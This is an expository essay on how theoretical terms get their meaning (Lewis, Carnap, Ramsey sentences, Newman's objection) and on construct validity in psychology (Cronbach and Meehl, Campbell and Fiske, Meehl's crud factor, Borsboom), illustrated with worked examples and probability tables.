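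It is less clear what to say if several realizations exist. Suppose the story is also true of Green, White and Scarlet. For Carnap, the story would be true, and "X" would name Plum or Green, with no fact about which. For Lewis, the story would be false, and "X" would name nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. He thought Carnap's arbitrary choice treated the theory too much like a calculating device. He also thought scientists could reasonably hope for a theory with only one realization in fact, though he did not claim that a second was impossible. He suggested finding out what people would say about a theory if they came to think it had two realizations. He would be right if they called it false, and Carnap would be right if they called it true. Many psychologists would probably call it unfinished instead.

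Under Lewis's definitions, a theorist who asserts T[t] is committed to exactly one realization, while the Ramsey sentence requires only at least one. Lewis accepted this stronger commitment because he thought that a theorist who introduces names without explaining them implicitly claims that there is just one set of things for them to name.

Finally, a story can be slightly wrong. If Y went to the attic at 11:37, strictly nobody fits the detective's account, but the guests would still say that Y is Peacock. Lewis therefore let the names refer to whatever comes nearest to fitting, provided that it comes near enough and nothing else comes equally near. He admitted that "near enough" is hard to analyse. We can make it more precise by weakening the theory before defining anything. In the anxiety network, we could require a pair of attributes to satisfy at least four of the five laws. The defining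 sentence would then consist of five alternatives joined by "or", each leaving out one law. A psychologist could be wrong about any one law and still be talking about anxiety, so the construct could survive a change of theory that replaced one law. But weakening the condition also increases the risk that several pairs fit.

### Mental states as occupants of roles

Lewis developed this method mainly to explain what words such as "pain" and "belief" mean. He asked readers to treat everyday psychology as the theory T by collecting the platitudes that everyone knows about mental states, such as that injuries tend to cause pain, and that pain tends to make people wince and want it to stop. Most of these platitudes have the form "a certain combination of mental states and stimuli tends to cause certain other mental states and responses". Because a few platitudes may be wrong, the theory requires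 only that most of them are true.

The platitudes describe mental states partly by their effects on each other, so defining pain in terms of the desire for it to stop, and that desire in terms of pain, would be circular. Lewis's method avoids this by replacing all the mental words with variables at once. Apart from these variables, the defining sentence contains only words for stimuli, responses and causal relations, and it defines all the mental words together. On this account, pain is whatever state occupies a certain causal role, meaning that it has the causes and effects the platitudes attribute to pain.

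It follows that if physiologists find out which state occupies the role, they have found out what pain is. Lewis set out the argument like this:

Mental state M = the occupant of causal role R (by the definition of M)
Neural state N = the occupant of causal role R (by physiology)
Therefore, mental state M = neural state N

On Lewis's account, the conclusion that a mental state is a neural state follows from the two premises, just as the guests had to conclude that X was Plum. Many philosophers had thought instead that scientists would first find that the two states always occur together, and would then choose to treat them as one because this makes for a simpler theory.

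The second premise is that N is *the* occupant of the role, so physiologists would also need to know that nothing else occupies it. In an example from *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, biologists posit a hormone as the substance that certain cells secrete under certain conditions and that controls the rate of a certain reaction. Biochemists who later find a substance that does all this can rule out rivals if they know, for example, that the gland in question secretes nothing else. Lewis thought that biologists often have such knowledge. It is likely to be harder to get about a brain, where a great many states change together. Someone who already accepts everyday psychology only needs to find one state that fits, because that theory implies that the role has only one occupant.

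Lewis allowed that different states, neural or otherwise, might occupy the role of pain in different species, or even in different people.

Lewis's account also shows how we can explain behaviour by mentioning only someone's state of mind. The explanation "She took the umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry" cites no law. But on this account, nobody has beliefs or wants unless some states occupy those roles, and the roles consist of lawful connections with behaviour. Saying that she has the belief therefore already implies the laws.

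An obvious objection is that nobody ever introduced the word "pain" as part of a theory. Lewis agreed that the story of such an introduction is a myth, which he took from Wilfrid Sellars. He hypothesised that our mental words mean what they would have meant if the myth were true. As one piece of evidence, he pointed out that many philosophers have found it plausible to define mental states by behaviour, which would be natural if the platitudes linking mental states to behaviour were part of what mental words mean. He said that he had not tested the hypothesis.

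Because the mental words get their meaning together, none of them would refer to anything if most of the platitudes turned out to be false. Nobody would ever have been in pain or believed anything, which is hard to accept. Someone with a toothache is likely to be more certain of the pain than of any general truth about what pain causes, so for that person the platitudes describe pain but don't define it.

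### Four relays in a box

Realizations are easier to count in a small imaginary machine. It is a closed box with a button and a lamp on the outside and four relays (electrically operated switches), called a, b, c and d, on the inside. The button triggers a, which triggers b, which lights the lamp. The button also triggers c, which triggers d, which also lights the lamp.

A theorist who has not opened the box puts forward a theory with two new names: the button triggers Alpha, Alpha triggers a different relay, Beta, and Beta lights the lamp. The Ramsey sentence is:

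"The button triggers some x, x triggers a distinct y, and y lights the lamp."

The button triggers only a and c, so x must be one of these. If x is a, y must be b, and if x is c, y must be d. The theory therefore has two realizations, (a, b) and (c, d). According to Lewis, "Alpha" then names nothing, whereas according to Carnap it names a or c, but nothing determines which.

Two realizations also cause trouble for anyone who hopes to do without the names. Suppose a is made of copper and c is not, and we translate "Alpha is copper" as "some x and y fit the theory, and x is copper". The translation is true because of a. But the translation of the denial, "some x and y fit the theory, and x is not copper", is also true because of c. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a translation that makes a claim and its denial both true breaks the ordinary laws of logic.

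Now the theorist adds the law "heat disables x", which is true only of a. Only (a, b) fits the enlarged theory, so Alpha is a and Beta is b. The new law doesn't mention y, but it also settles what "Beta" names, because a triggers only b. Similarly, a psychologist may make one construct more definite by discovering a law about another.

Adding a law does not always leave exactly one realization. If heat disabled both a and c, there would still be two, and if it disabled neither, there would be none. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* makes the general point that strengthening a theory lowers the risk of several realizations but raises the risk of none.

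A technician who opens the box can now make the kind of identification Lewis described. If the technician finds that relays a and b do what the theory requires, and that no other pair does, it follows that Alpha is relay a. Observing the lamp alone would not have established this, because c and d would still light it if a were disabled.

### Newman's objection

This example works only because we already know what "triggers" means. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman had shown what happens without such knowledge. He was criticizing Bertrand Russell's view, in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), that we know only the structure of the parts of the world that nobody perceives. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. Newman's example was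 a group of people, some of whom know each other. We can draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other. The drawing then has the same structure as the group, even though dots are nothing like people and lines are nothing like acquaintance.

On Russell's view, then, all we can say about the unperceived world is that there is some relation R between its parts that gives it a certain structure. Newman objected that this is trivial. In Russell's own logic, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation. Given enough objects, we can always choose pairs that produce the structure we want, so we learn only how many things the unperceived world contains.

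We can see this by applying the objection to the box. Let us leave out the law about heat, count lighting the lamp as triggering it, and replace "triggers" with "some relation R":

"There is a relation R such that the button bears R to some x, x bears R to a distinct y, and y bears R to the lamp."

Relays d and a have no effect on each other, but they fit the sentence if we let R hold between the button and d, between d and a, between a and the lamp, and between nothing else. We can do the same for any two relays in either order. There are four choices for x and three remaining choices for y, so all 12 ordered pairs qualify. The sentence now implies only that the box contains at least two relays. If we put the law about heat back and let "heat disables" keep its ordinary meaning, x must be a, but y can still be any of the other three.

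Newman anticipated and answered the objection that such an R is only a list of pairs and not a real relation. In his example, four objects are named a, α, β and γ, and a relation holds between a and each of the others but between no other two. This relation is more than a list, because it holds between two objects exactly when their names belong to different alphabets. Requiring R to be an *important* relation does not help either. If we know nothing about the relations between unperceived things except which things they connect, we have no basis for calling one more important than another.

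Newman concluded that Russell had to admit direct knowledge of at least one relation between unperceived events, such as being causally next to each other. Russell largely agreed. In a letter of April 1928, he said he was "somewhat ashamed at not having noticed the point" and explained that he had always assumed a relation that we can perceive and that can also connect perceived events with unperceived ones. Grattan-Guinness (2012) reprints the correspondence in *Logic, Topology and Physics*. How much Russell meant to concede is somewhat uncertain, because Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the letter.

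In 1985 the philosophers William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman used Newman's argument against the view that a Ramsey sentence captures a theory's claims about the hidden structure of the world. Ketland develops their argument in detail in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*. If a theory is consistent and agrees with everything observable, and there are enough things in the world, then its Ramsey sentence is almost bound to be true. This differs slightly from Newman's result about Russell. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) warns against the common mistake of thinking that a Ramsey sentence states only how many things there are. The old terms keep their meanings in it, so the theory must also be right about what they describe. Raatikainen reports that several philosophers have defended Ramsey sentences against the objection and that the matter remains unsettled.

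### What Lewis's reply costs

Lewis encountered a similar argument in a 1967 proof by the philosopher John Winnie that scientific theories cannot have just one realization. Winnie let some old terms change their meaning, but only as applied to hidden things. In the box, "triggers" would keep its meaning for things we can see, such as buttons and lamps, but we could reinterpret it for the relays. Suppose we reinterpret "triggers" and "heat disables" by exchanging the roles of a and d, so that whatever was true of a under the old meanings is now true of d, and vice versa. Then the button "triggers" d, d "triggers" b, b lights the lamp, and heat "disables" d. So (d, b) fits the enlarged theory, which had seemed to have only one realization.

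*How to Define Theoretical Terms* accepts the proof but denies that such cases are realizations, because in a realization the old terms must keep their existing meanings. Words such as "triggers" and "is bigger than" apply both to things we can see and to things we can't, and Lewis saw no reason why they should lose their fixed meaning when we apply them to hidden things. The same reply works against Newman. If "triggers" has its ordinary meaning, d and a do not fit the theory, because d does not trigger a.

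This reply seems right about how people use such words. An electrician who says that one relay triggers another means the same thing whether the box is open or closed. But if we accept the reply, we can't define hidden states by observation and logic alone, because we must already understand what it is for one hidden thing to cause another. Newman had pointed out a difficulty with this. Presumably we learn such a relation from things we perceive, and then have to extend it to atoms. And if we can know one such relation directly, it is not obvious why we couldn't also know other things about the unperceived world directly.

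Some philosophers have proposed a different restriction, limiting what the variables can stand for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, arguments that reinterpret terms as Winnie does remain a severe problem for Lewis's account unless there is some such limit. Lewis later suggested allowing only properties that mark out natural kinds, the groupings that exist in nature whether or not anyone has a word for them. This would exclude a relation that consists of three arbitrary pairs. Dewar (2017) argues in *Ramsey equivalence* that even with such a restriction, a Ramsey sentence is not a plausible statement of a theory's structural content. This is less of a problem for Lewis, whose definitions also use the ordinary meaning of causal words, than for people who think structure is all we can know.

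How much this matters to psychologists depends on how they state their laws. Suppose a psychologist writes the anxiety network entirely in correlations, requiring an attribute that correlates .8 with the questionnaire and to some stated degree with sweating and with a second attribute. A statistician can invent a number for each student so that the numbers have these correlations, provided that the group of students is large enough and the required correlations are compatible with each other and with the recorded scores. The invented numbers would then fit the network as well as anxiety does. To exclude them, the psychologist has to claim that anxiety *causes* students to score higher and to sweat, which a table of correlations does not establish.

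## Testing a measure against the network

One of the five laws in the anxiety network is that students who are more prone to anxiety score higher on the questionnaire. Anyone who publishes a new test of anxiety is in effect asking other psychologists to add a law like this to a network they already accept. Cronbach and Meehl pictured the new law as a claim that a certain share of the variance in scores, their spread from person to person, comes from the construct. The enlarged network implies how the scores should relate to other observables, and the investigator collects data to test these predictions.

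Suppose a psychologist claims that 64 per cent of the variance in scores on a new test, X, comes from proneness to anxiety. If the relation is linear, the share of variance is the square of the correlation, so the claim means that X correlates .8 with proneness. Suppose also that earlier research puts the correlation between proneness and sweating after bad news at .6. If X is related to sweating only through proneness, X and sweating should correlate .8 × .6 = .48. Researchers can't check the .8 or the .6 directly because they can't observe proneness, but they can check the .48 by giving people the test and measuring how much they sweat after bad news.

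In Cronbach and Meehl's invented example, test X correlates .50 with sweating, which is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. Psychologists had often justified tests by showing that the scores predicted an outcome they cared about, called the criterion. An employer, for example, may care about something that a block test predicts without caring whether a worker can manipulate blocks. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of a given construct. It becomes an issue only when someone says that X measures *anxiety*.

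### Ruling out academic aspiration

X could also correlate .50 with sweating if it measured academic aspiration and ambitious students sweated when they heard that they had failed. Cronbach and Meehl therefore added more hypothetical findings. X correlates .55 with how much painful electric shocks impair people's thinking, in addition to its correlations of .45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale. Average scores are highest among patients with anxiety states, followed by patients with reactive depression, people with no diagnosis, and psychopathic personalities. X has negligible correlations with social class, career aims and values.

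The negligible correlations are the strongest evidence that X does not measure academic aspiration, since ambitious students presumably differ from others in the careers they want and what they value. The result with electric shocks also counts against aspiration, because shocks don't affect academic success. The .60 correlation between sweating at the threat of failing psychology and sweating at the threat of failing mathematics is less useful, because an ambitious student would sweat at both. The economic threat Cronbach and Meehl suggest would be a better test, because if X measures aspiration, its correlation with sweating should change when people face losing money instead of failing an exam.

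A negligible correlation supports a test only if the network does not predict a larger one. If psychologists believed that poverty makes people prone to anxiety, the negligible correlation between X and social class would be evidence against X as a measure of anxiety.

### Kinds of evidence

The same is true of the other evidence Cronbach and Meehl described. Investigators can compare groups that ought to differ, as the psychologists Louis Thurstone and Ernest Chave did when they tested their scale of attitudes toward the church. Church members and people who did not go to church scored differently. If they had not, there would have been serious doubt about the scale. But a perfect separation would also have been suspicious, because some people attend to please their families and some believers stay at home. Similarly, designers of intelligence tests for children choose questions that older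 children answer better, but they should distrust a question that correlates .95 with age.

Investigators can also look at how well the parts of a test agree. If dominance is a general tendency, people who give a dominant answer to one question should tend to do so on others. But answers can also agree because of something the test isn't meant to measure. On one test of how well students interpret data, scores depended partly on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question was about.

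Investigators can also test the same people again. Stable scores support the measure if the construct is a lasting trait, but count against it if the construct is a passing mood. Cronbach and Meehl thought investigators learn more if they change something between the two occasions. If personality test scores change greatly when people are told to make a good impression on an employer, they reveal little about how those people usually behave. If coaching improves both pupils' test scores and their schoolwork, the scores may well reflect intellectual ability, but if it improves only the scores, they are a poor measure of that ability. Stanley Porteus found that patients who had undergone brain operations did worse on his maze test but not on conventional verbal tests, and argued that the maze was a better measure of the ability to plan. His argument assumes that such operations damage planning,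 and that assumption is itself part of a network.

Finally, investigators can watch how people arrive at their answers. They may find, for example, that pupils who do badly on a mathematics test have misread the questions.

Cronbach and Meehl gave more weight to successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour than to many predictions about similar ones, so the Psychopathic Deviate scale impressed them. The careless hunters and the professional actors scored high on it. High school students whom their classmates judged least responsible scored, on average, more than a standard deviation above those judged most responsible, and people with low scores tended to strike others as good-natured. A rival explanation of the scale would have to account for all these results.

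### The thermometer and the hand

The first reason to trust a measure is often that it agrees with a cruder one, which it may later replace. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of temperature, an idea that came from noticing that some things feel hotter than others. A column of mercury turned out to rise when things felt hotter, though it does not look like a measure of hotness. Observers also agreed well about its height, and it let them find regularities they had missed by touch. For instance, samples of one material melt at nearly the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rises almost linearly with the height of the mercury. Later, the kinetic theory explained why heat makes mercury expand.

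By then people trusted the thermometer more than their hands. A metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same cold kitchen, but if a thermometer gives the same reading for both, we conclude that the difference we felt was not a difference in temperature.

Cronbach and Meehl saw the same development in intelligence testing. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. Without this agreement, psychologists would have discarded the scale, as they had discarded reaction time. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists looked for something in the child's personality or study habits that had misled the teachers. The thermometer seems the stronger case, since melting points and gas pressures supported it independently of anyone's sense of warmth,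 and a detailed theory explained how it worked.

### How much of the score is the construct

Cronbach and Meehl wanted investigators to estimate how much of a test's variance comes from the construct, rather than simply pronounce the test valid, and they showed how to set rough limits on that estimate. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a proposed test of creativity correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Since .40² = .16, at least 16 per cent of the reliable variance in the creativity scores is unrelated to creativity as we defined it, so at most 84 per cent can come from creativity.

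For a lower limit, we need something that creativity is known to affect. Cronbach and Meehl suggested laboratory puzzles such as Norman Maier's, in which people have to build a hat rack from two poles and a clamp. Suppose that the proposed test correlates .60 with success at such puzzles. If creativity is the only thing the two have in common, then

.60 = (correlation of test with creativity) × (correlation of puzzles with creativity).

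The second correlation can't be more than 1, so the first must be at least .60, and creativity must account for at least .60² = 36 per cent of the variance. Its share therefore lies between 36 and 84 per cent.

Cronbach and Meehl called the lower limit tentative because the test might overlap with the part of the puzzle scores that has nothing to do with creativity. Suppose persistence, which is unrelated to creativity, also raises scores on both. If the test correlates .5 with creativity and .5 with persistence, and the puzzles correlate .6 with each, then the test and the puzzles correlate .5 × .6 + .5 × .6 = .60, as before. But creativity now accounts for only .5² = 25 per cent of the variance in test scores. An investigator has to rule out such shared influences before trusting the lower limit.

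Researchers often forget these limits once they start using a test. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, described a common kind of article, in which the researcher reports that a test of introversion has validity coefficients of .40 or so, calls it the best available, and then treats every score as a measure of introversion. A test that correlates .40 with introversion shares only 16 per cent of its variance with it. If 80 per cent of the test's variance is reliable, four-fifths of that reliable part comes from something other than introversion, which may well explain why the test correlates with another measure.

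### Two traits and two methods

Two measures often correlate because of how investigators collect the data, not because the traits themselves are related. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated .63 with ratings of their voices, which he thought far too high to be true. The likely explanation is a halo effect, in which a rater who admires someone gives high marks for everything.

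Such an effect can make ratings of unrelated traits correlate. Suppose the same person rates two unrelated traits, and each rating correlates .6 with how much the rater likes the person being rated. If nothing else connects the two ratings, they will correlate .6 × .6 = .36. A psychologist who had only the ratings might develop a theory about why the two traits go together.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to detect this. They regarded every test as a combination of a trait and a method, and asked investigators to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and then correlate all the measures with one another. One of their examples uses data that G. D. Mayo had published on 166 people. Peers rated each person's intelligence and effort, and Mayo also had an objective measure of each trait.

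| | Intelligence, peer rating | Effort, peer rating | Intelligence, objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effort, peer rating** | .66 | | |
| **Intelligence, objective** | .46 | .29 | |
| **Effort, objective** | .46 | .40 | .10 |

Campbell and Fiske looked first for convergence, meaning that two methods of measuring the same trait should agree. Here they agree reasonably well, correlating at .46 for intelligence and .40 for effort. But these correlations should also be higher than those between measures that share neither trait nor method, and peers' ratings of intelligence also correlated at .46 with the objective measure of effort. Without the rest of the table, the agreement on intelligence would have looked like good evidence that peers can judge it.

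Campbell and Fiske also wanted two measures of one trait to agree better than measures of different traits that share a method. The peer ratings of intelligence and effort fail this test badly, since they correlate .66. The objective measures of the two traits correlate only .10, so most of the apparent connection between the traits probably comes from the peers who did the rating. With three or more traits, investigators can also check whether the pattern of correlations among the traits is similar for every method.

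The same problem arose in a study of rats' drives. When the experimenter measured both hunger and thirst by how much the rats ran in an activity wheel, the two correlated .87, about as highly as each measure correlated with itself on a retest. But the wheel measure of hunger correlated only .48 with a measure from an obstruction box, in which a rat must get past an obstacle to reach what it wants. The wheel seems to have measured mainly how much a rat runs.

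Two methods are also not enough if they are too similar. In another of Campbell and Fiske's examples, tests measured people's knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts with questions in words or in pictures. Even scores that differed in both subject and format correlated .49 and .45. This might be because experience in a workshop teaches people both subjects, or because all the tests used multiple-choice answer sheets. We can't tell which explanation is right without a method that differs more from these two.

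An investigator who ignores method can also confirm a false theory. Suppose a theory implies that trait A is closely related to trait B but unrelated to trait C. The investigator measures A and B by questionnaire and C by watching people's behaviour. The two questionnaires agree with each other and not with the observations, as expected, but this could happen even if the theory were wrong, because only A and B were measured by the same method.

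Campbell and Fiske found that published measures rarely met all of their requirements. They saw the requirements as an extension of operationism. Researchers still had to specify definite procedures, but they needed at least two for each trait, as different from each other as possible. The psychologist Benton Underwood had warned that a researcher's operational definition might measure something quite different from what the researcher had in mind. Campbell and Fiske noted that he did not explain how the researcher could find out. Comparing one procedure with another is a way to check.

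If two methods fail to converge, perhaps only one measures the trait, or neither does, or there is no single trait to measure. Psychologists face this problem with cognitive control, the ability to keep to a goal despite distraction. They measure it with tasks such as the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of a word's ink and ignore the word's meaning. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* examined 198 correlations between such tasks and found a median of only .13. The tasks may be poor measures of individual differences, or "cognitive control" may be one name for several abilities.

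### When a prediction fails

Cronbach and Meehl distinguished three ways to interpret a failed prediction. The test may not measure the construct, the network may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor test of the prediction. Their example came from the psychoanalysis of their day, which connected paranoia with repressed homosexuality. Some clinicians believed that certain answers to the Rorschach inkblots were signs of homosexuality. If an investigator finds these answers no more often among paranoid patients than among others, either the signs or the theory of paranoia may be at fault, and we learn only that we can't rely on the two together.

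In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), Meehl wrote out everything that a prediction depends on:

(T and Aₜ and Aᵢ and Cₚ and Cₙ) → (if O₁, then O₂)

T is the theory the investigator wants to test. Aₜ stands for auxiliary theories about the subject matter, and Aᵢ for assumptions about the instruments. Cₚ is the condition that other things are equal, so that nothing outside the theory systematically influences the result. Cₙ is the condition that the experimenters did what they reported. Together, these imply that if we observe O₁, we will also observe O₂. If we observe O₁ without O₂, at least one of the five is false, but we can't determine which by logic alone.

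Meehl imagined an experiment that shows how many things can go wrong. It tests the theory that introverts and extraverts differ in how much they want company under stress. The experimenter tells some students that they got an F on an exam, then asks them to make up stories about pictures, which a scorer reads for signs of a wish for company. A questionnaire identifies the introverts. The prediction assumes that the F makes students anxious, that the stories reveal what they want at the moment, and that the questionnaire measures introversion. It also assumes that other things are equal, which may not be true. A student who usually gets an A may refuse to believe the news, or may be furious with whoever marked the exam, and the anger may affect the stories. A student who usually gets an F may hardly care. An assistant who hopes the theory is true may unintentionally give the news differently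 to different students.

Each assumption may be quite likely on its own. In another example, Meehl supposed that two auxiliary theories each have a probability of .85, that other things are equal with probability .80, and that the experimenters did as they reported with probability .90. If these are independent, the probability that all four hold is .85 × .85 × .80 × .90 = .52. So even if the theory is true, there is almost an even chance that something else in the derivation is false.

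The sample may also be too small. Suppose a theorist expects a correlation of at least .35, and the experiment has only a 60 per cent chance of detecting one of that size. Meehl compared this to a chemist testing for acids with slips of paper from a jar, knowing that 40 per cent are the wrong kind. Nobody would accept the chemist's negative results, but psychologists regularly count negative results from experiments like this one against a theory.

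An investigator can therefore always save a theory by blaming something else. According to Rubin (2025), the philosopher Imre Lakatos conceded that causal theories are not logically refutable. Following Lakatos, Meehl thought it sometimes reasonable to protect the core of a theory and change the assumptions around it. In *Appraising and Amending Theories*, he argued that this is worthwhile only for a theory with "money in the bank", meaning a record of correct predictions that would have been very surprising if the theory were false.

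### Dividing the blame

Suppose that before the experiment, an investigator assigns a probability of .7 to the test being valid and .9 to the network being correct, and treats the two as independent. If both are right, the predicted result has a probability of .9. If either is wrong, it has a probability of .3, since it might still happen for other reasons. Suppose the experiment then fails. The probability of this was .1 if both are right and .7 otherwise.

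We find the new probability of each possibility by multiplying its earlier probability by the chance of failure if it is true, then dividing by the sum of these products, which is .322.

| Test valid? | Network true? | Before | Chance of failure | Before × chance | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | .63 | .1 | .063 | .196 |
| Yes | No | .07 | .7 | .049 | .152 |
| No | Yes | .27 | .7 | .189 | .587 |
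| No | No | .03 | .7 | .021 | .065 |

The probability that the test is valid is now .196 + .152, or about .35, and the probability that the network is true is .196 + .587, or about .78. The test has lost half its credibility and the network much less, although the failed prediction relied equally on both. This agrees with Cronbach and Meehl's advice to give up the interpretation of the test when the network is very well confirmed, and to change the network when the test has the stronger record.

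The two claims are also no longer independent, because evidence that the test is valid now lowers the probability of the network. If later evidence established that the test was valid, only the top two rows would remain, and the probability of the network would fall to .196 / (.196 + .152), or about .56.

A failed prediction counts much against the test only if we have some reason to trust the network. Meehl thought that a new theory in areas such as personality or social psychology had perhaps one chance in ten of being true or close to it. If we start with .1 for the network instead of .9 and leave everything else the same, the failure lowers the probability that the test is valid only from .70 to .68, because we would have expected the prediction to fail whether or not the test was valid.

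### Predictions that test little

In the original example, a success would have raised the probability that the test is valid from .70 to .87. How much it rises depends on how likely the predicted result was if the test or the network was wrong. The example set this likelihood at .3. If it were .8, a success would raise the probability that the test is valid only to .72, and if it were .05, to .97.

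Meehl argued that psychologists are usually in the position of someone who gets from .70 to .72. Their theories often predict only that two things are correlated, or that one group will score higher than another, and in psychology almost everything is correlated with everything else. Meehl called this the crud factor. He and David Lykken had examined 57,000 Minnesota high school seniors' answers to a 1966 questionnaire about family, school, plans, religion and leisure. They compared 45 of the variables in pairs, and 92 per cent of the 990 pairs had a statistically significant relation, meaning one that would seldom appear by chance if the two variables were unrelated. For example, students without siblings were nearly twice as likely to be Presbyterian as Baptist, and members of one Lutheran synod were more likely than members of another to sing or play an instrument.

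Chance in sampling does not explain these relations. *Everything Is Correlated*, an anthology of writings on the subject, includes a simulation of 1,000 unrelated variables with 1,000 cases each. Only about two pairs in a thousand had a correlation stronger than .1. The relations in the Minnesota data are facts about the students and no doubt have causes, but so many causes are possible that a correlation gives little support to any one theory.

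Meehl calculated how often a worthless theory would pass. Suppose the typical correlation between variables is .30, and a researcher draws a theory from one pot and a pair of variables from another, then pretends that the theory predicts a positive relation between the variables. If the researcher divides people into a high and a low group on one variable, the groups' averages will differ by about 1.6 standard deviations on that variable and by about .30 × 1.6 = .48 on the other. With 37 people in each group, which Meehl found to be typical, the researcher has about a 64 per cent chance of detecting this difference. The direction was a guess, so the chance of success is half of that, or about one in three, whereas researchers who use the usual 5 per cent standard tend to think of it as one in twenty.

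The chance of success depends heavily on the typical correlation. If it were .10 instead of .30, the same researcher would succeed less than one time in ten. But with a thousand people in each group, even a correlation of .10 would be easy to detect, and the chance of success would be close to one in two. Meehl also exempted experiments that assign people to conditions at random, unless the result depends on a trait people bring with them, as it does in the study of introverts.

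He noted the odd consequence that in much of psychology, a larger sample makes it easier for a theory to pass a test, because the result only has to differ from zero. In physics, a more precise experiment is a harder test, because it can reveal a smaller departure from the number the theory predicts.

A reader of the published research may therefore be unable to tell a true theory from a false one. Meehl compared a true theory that implies a correlation of .50 with a wholly false theory. He assumed that researchers publish every success but only about a quarter of their failures. For the true theory, the auxiliary assumptions all hold about 52 per cent of the time, and the experiment then has a 96 per cent chance of detecting the effect, so about 50 studies in 100 succeed. Journals publish these and 13 of the failures, so 79 per cent of the published studies support the theory. (Meehl's own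 figure was 84 per cent, but he left out one of his two auxiliaries.) For the false theory, he assumed that researchers use pilot studies to find variables with a typical correlation of .40. Then 43 studies in 100 succeed, and 74 per cent of the published ones support the theory. This is consistent with the earlier observation in Meehl's (1978) *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* that theories in these areas are seldom refuted or confirmed, and mostly fade away when people lose interest.

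His remedy was to make riskier predictions. In an example from *Appraising and Amending Theories*, a theory of the weather earns little credit for predicting that it will rain next April. It earns more for predicting which five days it will rain, and more still for predicting the amount on each day. We should be impressed even if one of these amounts is slightly wrong. Similarly, Karl Popper, in a passage quoted in *Heads I win, tails you lose?*, admired the 1919 tests of Einstein's theory of gravity because the theory was incompatible with results that everyone before Einstein would have expected.

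Psychologists can rarely predict an exact number, but Meehl thought that predicting a range of values or the shape of a curve would be a great improvement. In the anxiety network, the prediction that high scorers repeat shorter strings of digits is weak, because the crud factor (the general tendency for things to correlate) might be enough to make it true. The prediction that the correlation lies between −.20 and −.35 is riskier. So is the prediction that recall recovers before the palms dry, because the crud factor gives no reason to expect that order.

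Revising a theory can easily remove this risk. Suppose that high scorers turn out to repeat strings of the same length as everyone else. The psychologist then notices that the expected difference does appear among students who care about their grades, and she adds this condition to the network. She chose the condition because it fits the data from these students, so the same data cannot test it. Cronbach and Meehl required an investigator in this position to collect new data, normally before publishing the revised theory, and they applied the same rule to a new way of scoring an old test. With enough new students, some difference between those who care about their grades and those who don't is likely to appear whether or not the theory is right, so she should also state beforehand how large a difference she expects.

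## Does a network fix what a test measures?

All these checks compare a test's scores with other observations. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) hold instead that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is a valid measure of temperature because temperature exists and differences in it move the mercury. A test's scores could have every correlation that a theory predicts even if the test met neither condition.

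### The right correlations from the wrong cause

Borsboom, in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, gives the example of a thunderstorm. Loud thunder tends to go with bright lightning because both depend on the distance and severity of the discharge. Microphone readings would therefore correlate almost perfectly with the brightness of the flashes. They would still measure only loudness because, he argues, differences in brightness do not cause differences in sound.

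The same thing can happen in the anxiety network. Suppose a new test asks people about their troubles, and they answer according to how much they like to complain. Suppose also that a harsh upbringing makes people prone to anxiety and, separately, inclined to complain. If upbringing correlates .9 with each trait and nothing else connects the two, the traits correlate .9 × .9, or about .8. The test scores will then correlate about .8 with proneness to anxiety, although anxiety has no effect on the scores.

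Scores on the false test should therefore have the same correlations that we calculated earlier for a genuine anxiety test, .48 with sweating after bad news and −.28 with the length of the string of digits that people can repeat. A psychologist could expose the false test with a treatment that calms people but leaves them as fond of complaining as before. Their palms should then sweat less after bad news, while their scores stay the same.

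The causal definition has a problem too. Taken literally, it makes a bathroom scale a valid measure of height. Tall people weigh more partly because they are tall, so differences in height cause differences in the scale's readings. Yet Borsboom points out that nobody would call the scale a valid measure of height, even though height and weight correlate about .80.

Borsboom also denies that validity comes in degrees, and he does not require the attribute to be the only cause of the scores. If anxiety caused 1 per cent of the variance in a questionnaire's scores and complaining caused the rest, the questionnaire would therefore count as a valid test of anxiety. He leaves the question of how well a test measures to the technical literature, though anyone choosing a test has to ask it. Elsewhere he describes a good test as one that lets the effect of the intended attribute through and blocks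 the effects of others. This rules out the bathroom scale, but a test can block other influences more or less completely, so meeting this standard is a matter of degree.

### Meaning and reference

Borsboom traces the trouble with networks to a confusion between meaning and reference. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have different meanings but both refer to Venus. In his view, Cronbach and Meehl's network gives a word like "intelligence" a meaning without any claim that the word refers to something in the world. Suppose that, in a theory, intelligence is positively related to general knowledge and negatively related to criminal behaviour. If IQ scores correlate .5 with scores on a knowledge test and −.4 with months spent in prison, the observations match the theory. A researcher can report this match without claiming that intelligence exists or that it affects answers to the IQ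 test.

The theory also doesn't single out one attribute. If intelligence is whatever correlates positively with knowledge and negatively with crime, years of schooling may qualify just as well. Borsboom thinks some theories in physics may be strict enough that only one quantity fits them, but that psychologists have only "nomological sketchwork".

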